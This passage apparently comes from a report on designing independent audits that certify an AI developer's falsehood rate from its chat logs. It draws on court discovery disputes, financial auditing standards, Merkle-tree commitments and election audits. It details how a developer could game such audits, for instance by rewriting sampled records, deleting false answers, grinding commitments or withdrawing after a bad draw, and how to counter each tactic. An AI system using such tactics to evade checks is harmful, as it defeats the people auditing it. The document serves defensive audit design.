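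OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. An automated tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, about 950 per conversation. According to the motion, Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing a month later. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The news organisations complain that even this version lacked many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

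They also allege that the whole negotiation over sample size rested on false claims about burden. OpenAI had told the court that it could not easily search its logs, but by June 2023 it had already put together the 78 million de-identified conversations. Its witness admitted this only at a second interview under oath in April 2026. An auditor negotiating with a developer would depend on the same kind of claim. At least one of OpenAI's estimates was unreliable. In August 2025, its witness expected removing personal details from 20 million conversations to take three to four weeks, but in a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that the work would not finish until the end of that month.

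Heavy redaction would especially damage a truthfulness audit, because a tool that removes personal details takes out names, dates, places and numbers, which a grader often needs to decide whether an answer is true. If the answer to a question about a named drug reads only "take [removed] twice a day", no one can grade it, and the auditor needs a rule for counting such records.

OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in August 2026. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the news organisations of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI told the judge that its opponents were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine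 practice in a heavily fought case. Microsoft, a co-defendant, also opposed the motion. Whitford's *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* (2026) reports that Microsoft feared "significant spillover prejudice" to its own defence if the plaintiffs won.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early October 2026. Wang had criticised OpenAI before, and the motion quotes her finding that its lawyers' objections had frustrated the witness's first interview. But a remark at a hearing that data is unusable is not a finding that OpenAI broke an order, and in February 2026 she said it was still an open question whether OpenAI had complied with the order of 13 May.

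The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose, but still let the news organisations use individual conversations as examples. OpenAI has made the sample central to its defence. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, asks the judge to decide the claims without a trial. It reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the plaintiffs' text in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%.

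Allowing only for chance, the true number for a sample of that size is between about 15 and 36, which is a low rate either way. The disputed replacements probably would not change that. If the million or so deleted conversations had contained copied text at ten times the rate of the rest, the count would have been about 35 instead of 24. Redaction could distort the figure more, because a search for exact wording misses any passage in which a tool has removed a name.

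OpenAI also cites its opponents' experts, whose rates run from 0.00011% down to 0.000002%. The lowest rate would equal less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have divided by something other than the number of conversations, perhaps the number of individual answers. A certifier that publishes a falsehood rate should therefore also state what it counted.

In a separate test, OpenAI's expert prompted the company's models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. That result is compatible with a copying rate as high as 0.004%, more than 30 times the rate in the logs of real conversations. The test would have been too small to confirm a rate as low as the one in the logs even if its prompts had resembled what users ask.

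### Who drew the samples, and what the other side could check

In both cases, the developer's staff drew the sample. Van Keulen required Anthropic to select the records at random but did not specify a method or a way for the publishers to confirm that the selection was random. The publishers could count the records, check the dates, and see that each answer came with its prompt. They could also look for their own test prompts, which should have turned up about as often as other records from the same days. They could not repeat the draw or check whether the set of records it was drawn from was complete.

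Van Keulen's bar on disputing the sample protected the publishers by preventing Anthropic from dismissing an unfavourable sample as unrepresentative. It did not address the risk that the developer might draw a favourable sample and rely on it. This is the main danger in certification, because the developer wants to use the sample as evidence. An auditor would need the developer to accept the result in advance, as Anthropic had to, but the auditor would also need to keep the right to challenge how the developer drew the sample. The news organisations are asking for something similar in New York.

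The plaintiffs suing OpenAI could check more than the music publishers could, because they had questioned OpenAI's witness under oath and received its lawyers' account of the replaced records. But they could not read the original conversations, so they could not tell whether the replacements resembled them. The information they did get took more than a year of motions and hearings to obtain, and some of it came after the deadline for gathering evidence.

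A certifier can't question witnesses under oath or ask a judge for sanctions, but because the developer needs the certificate, the certifier can refuse to issue it until it receives the records it asked for. A plaintiff doesn't have this advantage, since missing records in a lawsuit usually hurt the side that needs them to prove its case.

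## How do financial auditors keep control of the items they test?

Accounting firms check companies' accounts every year without the power to question anyone under oath. The company keeps the books, holds most of the documents behind them and wants a favourable opinion, so its auditor is in much the same position as a truthfulness certifier. The profession has written standards for this situation, some of them prompted by famous failures. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) adapts for the United Kingdom.

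### Who picks the items

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, the auditor should select items so that every item in the population has a chance to enter the sample. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) has the same rule. Both make selection the auditor's job. If the company cannot produce a document the auditor picked, the auditor will usually count that item as an error.

Auditors then project the errors in their sample onto the whole population, much as a certifier would. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds that the 50 items are overstated by $3,000 in total. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000.

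Auditors also check some items because they are large or look suspicious. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, allows this but bars auditors from projecting the results to the whole population. If an auditor picks the 20 oddest of 1,000 invoices and finds errors in five, the auditor cannot conclude that 250 of the 1,000 are wrong. The same limit would apply to OpenAI's tests on conversations that users had flagged.

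Accounting standards accept "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system and tries not to favour any of them. This is tolerable in a financial audit because the auditor's opinion contains no error rate. The auditor only has to conclude that the accounts are free of errors large enough to matter, and can draw on other evidence as well as the sample. Haphazard selection is too loose for a certifier, because a certificate states an error rate and nobody can calculate a reliable one from records picked this way. A certifier should therefore insist on a random draw, which the PCAOB treats as one acceptable method among several.

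### Testing the company's list in both directions

Auditors pick the items they test, but usually from a list that the company's own software produced. When a company publishes its accounts, it claims that the transactions in them took place (existence or occurrence) and that the accounts leave nothing out (completeness). Auditors test these two claims by working in opposite directions.

Suppose a manufacturer delivers hospital beds to a clinic in June. The driver gets a signature on a delivery note, the accounts department sends an invoice for $12,000, and a clerk enters the sale in the ledger. To test existence, the auditor picks the ledger entry and asks for the invoice and the signed delivery note. If someone invented the sale, there should be no genuine note.

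To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor picks a delivery note and looks for the sale in the ledger. If the clerk never entered the sale, there will be no matching entry. Starting from the ledger could not reveal this, because there would be no entry to pick. The PCAOB's sampling standard recommends shipping documents for finding unrecorded sales. For unrecorded purchases, it suggests looking at payments made after year-end, since these often settle debts that should already have been in the accounts.

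Companies that cheat usually overstate their sales and understate their debts, so the main danger is invented sales and missing debts. A developer seeking a certificate would want few false answers in its log, so false answers are like debts in this respect. If someone had removed half the false answers in the running example, the auditor could trace every sampled record to a real conversation and the model would still pass. Working from the log can reveal padding with automated queries, but to find deletions the auditor has to start from evidence of conversations from another source.

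The standards require auditors to check the list they sample from. According to AS 1105, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. Controls are the procedures and software settings that prevent or catch mistakes, such as limits on who can change a database. In its guidance, the FRC also expects auditors to gather evidence that the population is complete before they rely on a sample from it. With a list of unpaid invoices, for example, an auditor can add up the amounts, compare the total with the one in the accounts, and look for gaps in the invoice numbers.

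Testing controls is often cheaper than testing the data, but it gives less protection against a dishonest company. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that managers can override controls that otherwise seem to work well. For a chat log, a test of controls might show that ordinary engineers cannot delete records, but it would be much weaker evidence that nobody had deleted any on an executive's instructions.

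These tests are also too small for a certifier, who needs to detect much smaller gaps. AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor who will tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control and finds no failures in 60 items. The auditor may reasonably accept the control, because if 5% of all items were faulty, a random 60 would all be sound less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). In the running example, a gap of about one conversation in 200 could let the model pass. If an auditor had independent evidence of 60 random conversations and looked for each in the log, it would miss a gap of that size about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing conversation, it would have to look for about 600.

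Auditors do not always do this work properly. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* describes a PCAOB bulletin on common deficiencies that inspectors found at audit firms. The bulletin's main advice was that auditors should understand where the company's data comes from before deciding how to test it.

The PCAOB has also tightened the rules for data that a company receives from outsiders and passes on electronically to the auditor, such as a bank statement that it downloaded itself. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors have to understand the source of the data and how the company received, stored and processed it (PCAOB, 2025). They also have to test whether the company changed the data, or test the controls that would prevent changes. It would be sensible to apply the same rule in a truthfulness audit when traffic figures from a cloud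 provider reach the auditor through the developer.

### Keeping the company guessing

Phar-Mor, an Ohio chain of discount drugstores, shows what can happen when a company knows where its auditors will look. The chain lost money trying to undercut Wal-Mart, and its managers hid the losses. The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) explains how the managers covered a $12 million loss before one audit. They divided it among the chain's 129 stores and inflated the recorded value of each store's stock by about $93,000.

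Phar-Mor's auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, checked the stock in four of the company's 129 stores. According to Gilmore and colleagues, Coopers told Phar-Mor months in advance which stores it would visit, and everything appeared to be in order when the auditors arrived. An American Bankruptcy Institute article also reports that the auditors told management which stores they would visit.

The advance notice probably did more harm than the small sample of four stores. If every store had false stock, as the documentary describes, any surprise visit would have been to an affected store. Even if only half the stores had false stock, four chosen at random would have included at least one of them about 94% of the time. If one store in ten had it, the figure would have been about 35%. The auditors would still have had to recognise the problem.

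MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* puts the overstatement of Phar-Mor's earnings at $985 million over three years. A federal jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable to a group of investors for fraud. In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand*, Chief Judge Ziegler (1996) let most of the verdict stand, although he called part of the case "an exceedingly close question". He threw out the claims based on the accounts for 1984 to 1986 because the investors had not proved that those accounts were materially wrong. For the later years, he found enough evidence that Coopers would have discovered the fraud if it had followed auditing standards.

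Coopers' lawyer told the documentary makers that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and witnesses at the trial testified that a proper audit will not necessarily detect fraud by managers who work together. That defence is reasonable when managers forge documents well, but it is much less convincing as an explanation for the advance notice, because the auditors could easily have kept the names of the four stores secret.

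Auditors can also reveal their sample during a visit. The Journal of Accountancy describes managers who follow the auditors around a warehouse, write down which items they count, and later add fictitious stock to the items the auditors did not count.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should make some of their procedures unpredictable from year to year, for example by arriving unannounced, changing the timing or testing items that would normally be too small to attract attention. Where there is a risk of fraud, the PCAOB suggests counting cash by surprise and counting the stock at every location on the same date, so that a company can't move goods between warehouses ahead of the auditors. It also suggests opening boxes and checking that stacks of goods are not hollow.

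A truthfulness auditor would have less to hide, because a random draw from a whole month's log leaves the developer no particular group of records to tidy up. But a developer that knew the auditor would sample June could give users a slower, more careful model in June and switch back in July. The auditor should therefore fix the dates in advance and keep them from the developer until the period has ended. Copying the same-day stock count would also help. The auditor would take the records of every product and region at the same moment, so that the count doesn't miss conversations that support staff are moving between systems. The auditor would have to keep the random draw, and any accounts it uses to send test questions, secret until the developer could no longer change the log.

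### Writing to the customers

Checking documents gives little protection if the company can forge them. In December 1938, investigators discovered that the president of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had been reporting inventory and customer debts that did not exist. He called himself F. Donald Coster, but he was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler whose brothers were helping him under false names. The story spans more than a decade and two continents (Foster and Strauch, 2009, *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference*).

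About $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets was fictitious. Much of it supposedly came from a trade in raw drugs through Canadian warehouses, for which the brothers had produced purchase orders, invoices and shipping papers. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, checked the accounts against these documents and found that they agreed. They did not inspect the stock or write to the customers, and the profession did not then require either. The American Institute of Accountants made both normal procedure in 1939.

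Musica's paperwork would have passed a test in either direction, from ledger to documents or from documents to ledger, because the same people had written both. A developer's chat log could pass for the same reason if the developer's own servers produced both the log and the technical records the auditor checked it against. Both tests are useful only if the two sets of records come from people who are unlikely to be working together.

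Auditors usually get independent evidence about a debt through a confirmation, a reply that a customer, bank or supplier sends directly to the auditor. In the example of the hospital beds, the auditor might ask the clinic whether it owed the manufacturer $12,000 on 30 June. Leaving the amount blank can be more reliable, because the clinic has to look up the figure, but fewer customers reply. Auditors can also ask customers to reply only if they disagree, but silence may then mean either that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter. Under the PCAOB's revised standard on confirmations, *AS 2310* (2023), such letters are not sufficient evidence on their own.

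The revised standard, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor to choose the items and to send requests and receive replies directly. Auditors should be suspicious if a reply comes from a different address, has no signature or does not include the original request. If a customer sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor should ask for it again and treat the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. An outside service may carry the messages, but the auditor must not use one whose safeguards the company could override.

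Even so, a customer may collude with the company and confirm a false balance, as the standard on fraud recognises. Audit firms have also neglected basic steps. Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), on securities regulation, reports that PCAOB inspectors found auditors who had not considered checking the source of electronic replies, and others who had not kept proper control of the process. The Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, records that the PCAOB had taken enforcement action against auditors for similar failures. These firms failed despite decades of experience and regular inspections, so a new kind of auditor would probably make the same mistakes unless someone checked its work too.

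### How a chat log differs from a ledger

The clinic that bought the beds keeps its own accounts and does not want to pay for goods it did not receive. Its bank also has a record of the payment. In a chat, the only other party is the user, who usually keeps no separate record. The chat history users see normally comes from the developer's servers, so a developer that altered a conversation in its log could also alter the user's copy. Some users would have exported or photographed the original, but the auditor could not count on finding those users.

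The auditor usually would not know who the users were either. The developer may have their email addresses, but people who use a chatbot without logging in may be impossible to reach. If the developer passed on the auditor's questions through its own app, it would be an intermediary that could override its own safeguards, which the PCAOB forbids. The auditor could ask for the addresses and write to users itself. It would then have to check that the addresses belonged to real users, and many people would be unhappy to learn that a stranger had been reading their conversations.

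When financial auditors cannot find a suitable person to ask, the PCAOB requires them to look for other evidence, such as a later payment from the customer or a shipping document. A free chat conversation involves no payment, and a monthly subscription shows that someone was a customer but not what they asked or how often.

Business traffic is more like a normal sale, because companies that use a model through the API generally pay according to use and so have a reason to check their bills. Their own software may also store the prompts and answers. An auditor could ask a random selection of these customers how many requests they sent in June and compare some of their stored answers with the developer's log. Customers with a zero-retention agreement may have the only copy. The evidence for a falsehood rate could therefore be better for API traffic than for a consumer chatbot, although customers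 would have to agree to share confidential material.

Confirmation also fails to uncover conversations missing from the log, because an auditor who picks conversations from the log and asks the users whether they took place will never ask about a missing one. In its sampling standard, the PCAOB likewise notes that confirming customers' recorded debts cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones. To find missing conversations, the auditor would have to start with users or send its own questions as a user.

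A chat log that the developer's staff have extracted and stripped of personal details is weak evidence by the PCAOB's general tests. The PCAOB's standard on evidence ranks independent sources above the company's own, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above converted copies. The log does badly on all three, and the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

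The other large difference is that an auditor can recalculate much of a ledger and should get the same total as any other accountant, whereas two graders may disagree about whether an answer is false. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem with invoices, and they deal with it by deciding in advance what counts as an error. In the FRC's example, a customer pays before the date on which the auditor asks about the debt, but the company receives the money shortly afterwards. The two sets of books disagree, although neither is wrong. A certifier needs similar rules for an answer that was correct when the user received it but out of date by the time the grader read it.

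Accounts also contain estimates, such as the share of customers who will never pay, and the auditor has to assess the judgement behind them. If the company relied on its own expert, AS 1105 requires the auditor to examine the expert's data, assumptions and methods. The more the company can influence the expert, the stronger the auditor's evidence has to be. A developer's automated grader is similar to a company's expert, so an auditor who used it would have to regrade some answers independently, including ones that the grader had passed as true.

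Financial auditors look for bias in estimates by comparing the previous year's estimates with what happened. A certifier could check its graders the same way, by comparing their verdicts on 1,000 of the previous year's answers with what is now known and seeing which way the mistakes went. If the graders had passed 12 false answers as true and marked three true ones as false, the certificate would have understated the falsehood rate by about 0.9 percentage points, more than the half-point difference between 2% and 1.5% in the running example.

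## What does fixing the log before the random draw achieve?

An auditor who picks records at random still has to get them from the developer, and the request reveals which records will be checked. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 200 false answers. If the developer's staff rewrote 51 of those before handing over the sample, the auditor would find 149, and the estimate would fall to 1.49% without any change to the other 9.99 million records.

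As a defence, the developer must fix the whole log before anyone knows which records will be sampled. The developer computes a short code from the log and gives the auditor the code and the number of records. Someone then generates a random number that neither side controls, and that number determines the sample. The developer hands over the selected records, each with a proof that it belongs to the log from which the code was computed.

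### Hashes and Merkle trees

The code comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The string begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A developer that has lodged a hash therefore cannot later produce a different text to match it.

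The only way to recover a record's text from its hash is to guess the text, hash the guess and compare. This is a risk with chat records, because someone might suspect that a particular user had asked a particular question. To prevent such guessing, the developer adds a long random string, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when it opens the record.

A single hash of the entire log would fix its contents, but the auditor would need the entire log to check one record against it. This works when the file is public, but a developer can't publish 10 million private conversations. After Georgia's primary runoff in June 2026, by contrast, officials published the vote totals that the counting machines had reported for each batch of ballots. According to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*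 (2026), a tweet at the start of the audit gave the file's SHA-256 hash, so anyone could confirm that the totals hadn't changed since then.

A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing the records in pairs. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet standard for public logs of website certificates, describes it as a binary tree in which "each non-leaf node is a hash of its children". Take a log of four records, R1 to R4, and write H for the hash function:

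h1 = H(R1), h2 = H(R2), h3 = H(R3), h4 = H(R4)

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The developer lodges the root and the count, four. If the draw then selects record 3, the developer hands over R3, its salt, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes R3 with its salt to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the lodged root, R3 is the record that the developer committed to. Changing even a comma in R3 would change h3 and every hash above it. The auditor sees only hashes of the other three records.

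The auditor also has to check that the record comes from the position drawn. In the calculation, h3 is to the left of h4 and h34 is to the right of h12, an order that only the third record produces. Without this check, if the draw picked an unfavorable record, the developer could supply a favorable one from elsewhere in the log, and its proof would still be valid.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 10 million records needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, so the proofs for a sample of 10,000 take less than 8 megabytes. An ordinary server could build the whole tree in minutes. *VCT* (2026) and similar designs add layers to match how people chat. In *VCT*, each question and its answer form one unit, the units of a conversation sit under a conversation root, and one user's conversation roots sit under an account root. An auditor who drew whole conversations from such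 a tree could check that the developer had not left out an awkward turn in the middle.

The number of log entries matters as much as the root, because it sets the range of numbers from which the auditor draws. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a tree-based log of software updates for the Debian operating system. The log's server signs a statement containing the root, the number of entries, the time and the log's identity. To deal with an operator that shows different roots to different people, the design has the operator enter each root in a second log that someone else runs. A developer could likewise show different roots to two certifiers, so it is sensible to publish the root, which reveals nothing about the log's contents.

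### How many altered records the draw would catch

All 51 rewritten answers in the opening example would now fail, because the developer would have to open exactly those records. The developer could gain from altering records after the commitment only by doing so before the draw, without knowing which ones the auditor would see.

Suppose the developer alters m records out of N. One random draw misses them all with probability 1−m/N. The auditor makes n draws, so

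chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

With 10 million records and a sample of 10,000:

| Records altered after the commitment | Expected in the sample | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 50,000 | 50 | practically certain |

The developer would have to rewrite 50,000 answers to bring the falsehood rate down from 2% to 1.5%. The chance that the auditor would draw none of them is less than one in a billion billion. The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same record twice. If the auditor avoids repeats, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered records rises from 63.21% to 63.23%.

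A developer that wanted to cheat on this scale would do it before the commitment, so the table mostly describes fraud that nobody would attempt. The formula is more useful for working out how many bad records could have escaped detection. If all 10,000 records open correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3,000 records in the log are ones that the developer altered, lost or never had. Even if all of those were false answers, they would change the falsehood rate by only 0.03 percentage points. Checking a proof needs no human judgement, so an auditor who wanted a tighter limit could open more records than the graders read, though this would reduce users' privacy.

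### Why the random number has to come last

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) sets out the order of events for a different check, meant to let customers confirm that a company selling access to a language model ran the model it advertised. The company divides the model's calculation into pieces, commits to the numbers that pass between them, and then proves that a few randomly chosen pieces were done correctly. With a small model called TinyLlama, proving seven of the 47 pieces took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

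It is convenient to compute the choice of pieces from the commitment itself, because this avoids waiting for someone else's random number. Lim and Yong showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. The company fakes one of the numbers, computes the commitment, and checks which pieces the commitment selects. If a faked piece is among them, the company changes the fake slightly and tries again, which cryptographers call grinding. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, each try took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

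The same attack would work on a chat log, without the developer falsifying anything. The developer could change the salt on one record, recompute the 24 hashes above it, and see which 10,000 records the new root selected. A random sample from a log with a 2% falsehood rate contains fewer than 150 false answers about once in 12,000 draws. If each try took as long as Lim and Yong's, the developer would find such a sample in about two and a half minutes. Under the stricter rule that the whole confidence interval must lie below 1.5%, it would need roughly 160 million tries. That would take one laptop more than three weeks, or a couple of dozen laptops a day. Every record would still open correctly. The developer would first have to grade its entire log with an automated grader that agreed reasonably well with the auditor's. This would be expensive, but a company that sells language models could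 easily afford it.

If the random number comes from outside after the commitment, each commitment gets one draw and the developer can't preview it. Lim and Yong list several ways the developer could still get a second chance. It could register many commitments before the random number appears and afterwards claim that a lucky one was the real one, choose which day's random number to use, or start again under a new session name. They propose having an independent service record exactly one commitment for each audit, and tying any retry to the original request.

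In a truthfulness audit, the second chance would probably look innocent. The developer lodges a root, the draw goes badly, and someone then finds a bug in the program that exported the log. The bug may be real, but, as with repeated draws, each fresh start gives a model that should fail another chance to pass. The certifier could accept a corrected log and still publish the results of both draws.

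No protocol can force a developer to open its records after it has seen the draw, and Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusing to whoever runs the service. If a developer could withdraw then without consequences, it could apply every month until it got a favorable draw. A certifier should therefore treat withdrawal after the draw as a failed audit and say so publicly.

Lim and Yong built the software that separates the commitment from the proofs, but not the service that would record commitments and enforce these rules. They measured its speed without using an outside random number, so the full sequence still exists only as a specification.

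Their audit is also much less likely than the chat-log version to catch a single fault. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they proved three random pieces out of 161 (two more are always checked), so the audit would catch one faked piece less than 2% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits. One fake can be enough to change a model's answer, whereas a developer has to alter tens of thousands of records to change a percentage.

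### Steering the draw towards suspicious records

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, applied the same order to fine-tuning, extra training for a model that a customer may pay an outside company to do. The company records each training step, saves the model's state at intervals, and commits to these records and saved states. The auditor then draws steps at random and, for each one, repeats the computation from the nearest saved state.

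In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion parameters. The random draw selected ten steps. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, which had been reported as leaving the model unchanged, but repeating the step showed that the model had changed.

They also tested whether the company's own reports could point the auditor to the bad steps. Before the draw, their software ranked the steps by how unusual the reported figures were. The auditor then took most of the sample from the top 15% and the rest at random from everything else. Xia and colleagues compared how long an audit took when each method had at least a 90% chance of selecting a faulty step:

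| Planted faults | Steps checked, purely random | Steps checked, steered | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps with too large a learning rate | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Ten steps with too large a learning rate | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The learning rate controls how far each step changes the model, and setting it too high left visible signs in the reports. The skipped updates left none, so the steered sample put most of its checks in the wrong place. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know. They also timed the audits on a single honest training run, so the savings are best read as what is possible when the signals happen to be good.

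A truthfulness auditor could similarly give a higher chance of selection to conversations that users or an automated grader had flagged. The weights described earlier would correct for the unequal chances, so poor flags would make the estimate less precise without biasing it. The flags would have to be part of the committed records, or the developer could change them between the commitment and the draw. ReplayAudit's design also commits the company to the sampling rule, including which public random number will determine the draw.

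That random number is meant to come from drand, a public service that publishes random values at regular intervals and that no single operator controls. The design hashes the first value issued after the commitment with the committed records to start the draw. The 7-billion-parameter test used locally generated random numbers instead. Only a toy test with 20 steps used a drand value, and it caught a fabricated step.

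Hashing and committing added less than 1% to the time of each training step. Making the computation exactly repeatable added between 13% and 77%, but a truthfulness auditor reads stored answers and doesn't need to repeat the computation.

### Dice and paper ballots

American election officials already fix their records before the random draw. A risk-limiting audit checks the result reported by voting machines against a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported winner did not win, the audit has a known minimum chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the result. Colorado has run these audits in every election since 2017, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the timetable.

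Each county must keep a ballot manifest independently of the voting system, which lists every batch of ballots with its number of cards and the container that holds it. By two o'clock on the tenth day after the election, counties whose machines record each ballot separately must check that the number of machine records equals the number of cards on the manifest. They hash the manifest and the file of machine records, and upload both with their hashes. On the thirteenth day, the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die, at least 20 times. The digits seed a public random-number program that picks the ballots, and the state publishes the list of selected ballots before midnight.

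An undated Colorado working paper, *CORLA anonymity of CVR final*, gives the principle behind the three-day gap, which is that officials must publicly commit to the data, at least by publishing a hash, before anyone generates the random number. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) lists all 20 digits rolled that year. The selection software is open source, so anyone with the digits and the ballot list can repeat the draw.

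Other states use dice too. In November 2026, Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) reported that ten employees had rolled a 20-digit number on a livestream. Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind the same month, on a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reported that Texas officials chose the ballots by rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream.

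A certifier could copy nearly all of this, including the dice, and could also set its rules early, as Colorado does. The state publishes its risk limit, the largest acceptable chance of missing a wrong result, at least 32 days before election day. If the first round of ballots is inconclusive, the state draws more, using statistical methods designed for repeated looks at the data. A certifier that wanted the option of a second round would have to plan for it before the first, because the ordinary confidence interval allows for only one look.

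Chat logs have no equivalent of the paper ballots used in election audits. Voters mark the ballots themselves, counties store them in sealed containers, and members of different parties fetch the selected ones or watch county staff do it. An audit board that compares a ballot with the machine's record is therefore comparing two things that different people made. An auditor who opens a record from a chat log compares the developer's record with the developer's own earlier hash of it, so a match proves only that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed.

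### Records that the developer cannot or will not open

The auditor probably won't be able to read some of the 10,000 selected records. A disk may have failed, the developer's lawyers may object, or a privacy tool may have blacked out the answer. The auditor needs a rule for these cases before the draw, because the obvious ways of handling them help a dishonest developer.

Suppose the sample contains 200 false answers and the developer claims it can't find 51 of them. If the auditor drops the missing records, 149 false answers remain among 9,949, or 1.498%, and the model passes on the estimate alone. Replacing the missing records with fresh random ones helps the developer almost as much, since about one of the 51 replacements will be false and the developer needs to lose only a few more records to get the same result. If the auditor counts every missing record as false, the total stays at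 200 and the developer gains nothing by hiding records.

Financial auditors do the same with documents that a company can't produce, although the FRC's sampling standard first lets them try a suitable alternative check. In a truthfulness audit, the auditor could check a business customer's own copy of the conversation instead. If the developer still has the salt, hashing an exact copy with it will produce the committed hash.

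Election auditors had to solve a harder version of the problem, in which the ballot list itself is wrong. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, proved that the auditor only has to make an assumption about the missing ballots that are drawn, treating each as if it showed the votes that would hurt the reported winner most. Missing ballots turn up in the draw in proportion to their number, so the penalty grows as more ballots are missing. *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for in-person voting at remote locations, applies the same rule to paper ballots delayed or lost in the post.

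In the filtered log, from which someone has removed half the false answers, the auditor finds 101 falsehoods among the records that open. If 20 others do not open and are counted as false, the estimate is 121 in 10,000, or 1.21%, and the model passes. With 60 unopened records, the estimate is 161 in 10,000, or 1.61%, and the model fails. Under the stricter confidence-interval rule, about 25 unopened records would be enough for the model to fail.

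Counting missing records as false is hard on an honest developer. If 60 records went missing by accident, they would probably contain one false answer or none, yet the rule adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimate. A certifier that thought this too harsh could report a range, from 1.01% if every missing answer was true to 1.61% if every one was false. But the developer runs the storage system, knows the rule in advance, and can test whether its records open before applying for certification.

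A record with a name blacked out no longer matches its hash. The developer could commit to the redacted version, but then nobody could check what had been removed. It could instead hash the parts of each record separately, with a different salt for each, and combine the hashes in a small tree. To withhold a phone number, the developer would hand over that part's hash instead, and the rest of the record could still be checked. Without the separate salts, anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

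That protects the proof but doesn't help the graders. If redaction made 3% of the sampled answers impossible to grade, counting those 300 records as failures would put the model above the limit, however truthful it was. If the redactions were as heavy as those in the first version of OpenAI's court sample, such a strict count would probably fail any model. The order Colorado uses for ballots may work better. Audit boards examine the ballots first, and counties redact the choices on ballots that could identify a voter only after the time for recounts has passed. A truthfulness auditor would likewise read the original answers in confidence, and the developer would redact only what the certifier later published.

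### Deletion requests after the commitment

Users will keep deleting conversations after the developer has lodged the root, and the developer may have promised to honour their requests or be legally obliged to. If users delete 10,000 of the 10 million conversations in the three days before the draw, about ten of the deleted conversations will be in the sample. Counting all ten as false would add 0.1 percentage points to the sample's false rate, which is tolerable, but it would penalise the developer for honouring the requests.

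The FRC's standard covers a similar case. If an auditor testing payments selects a cheque that the company had cancelled, the auditor examines another one instead, but only after being satisfied that the cancellation was proper. The equivalent check is difficult in a chat log, because a developer that saw 51 awkward answers in the sample could claim that users had just deleted them.

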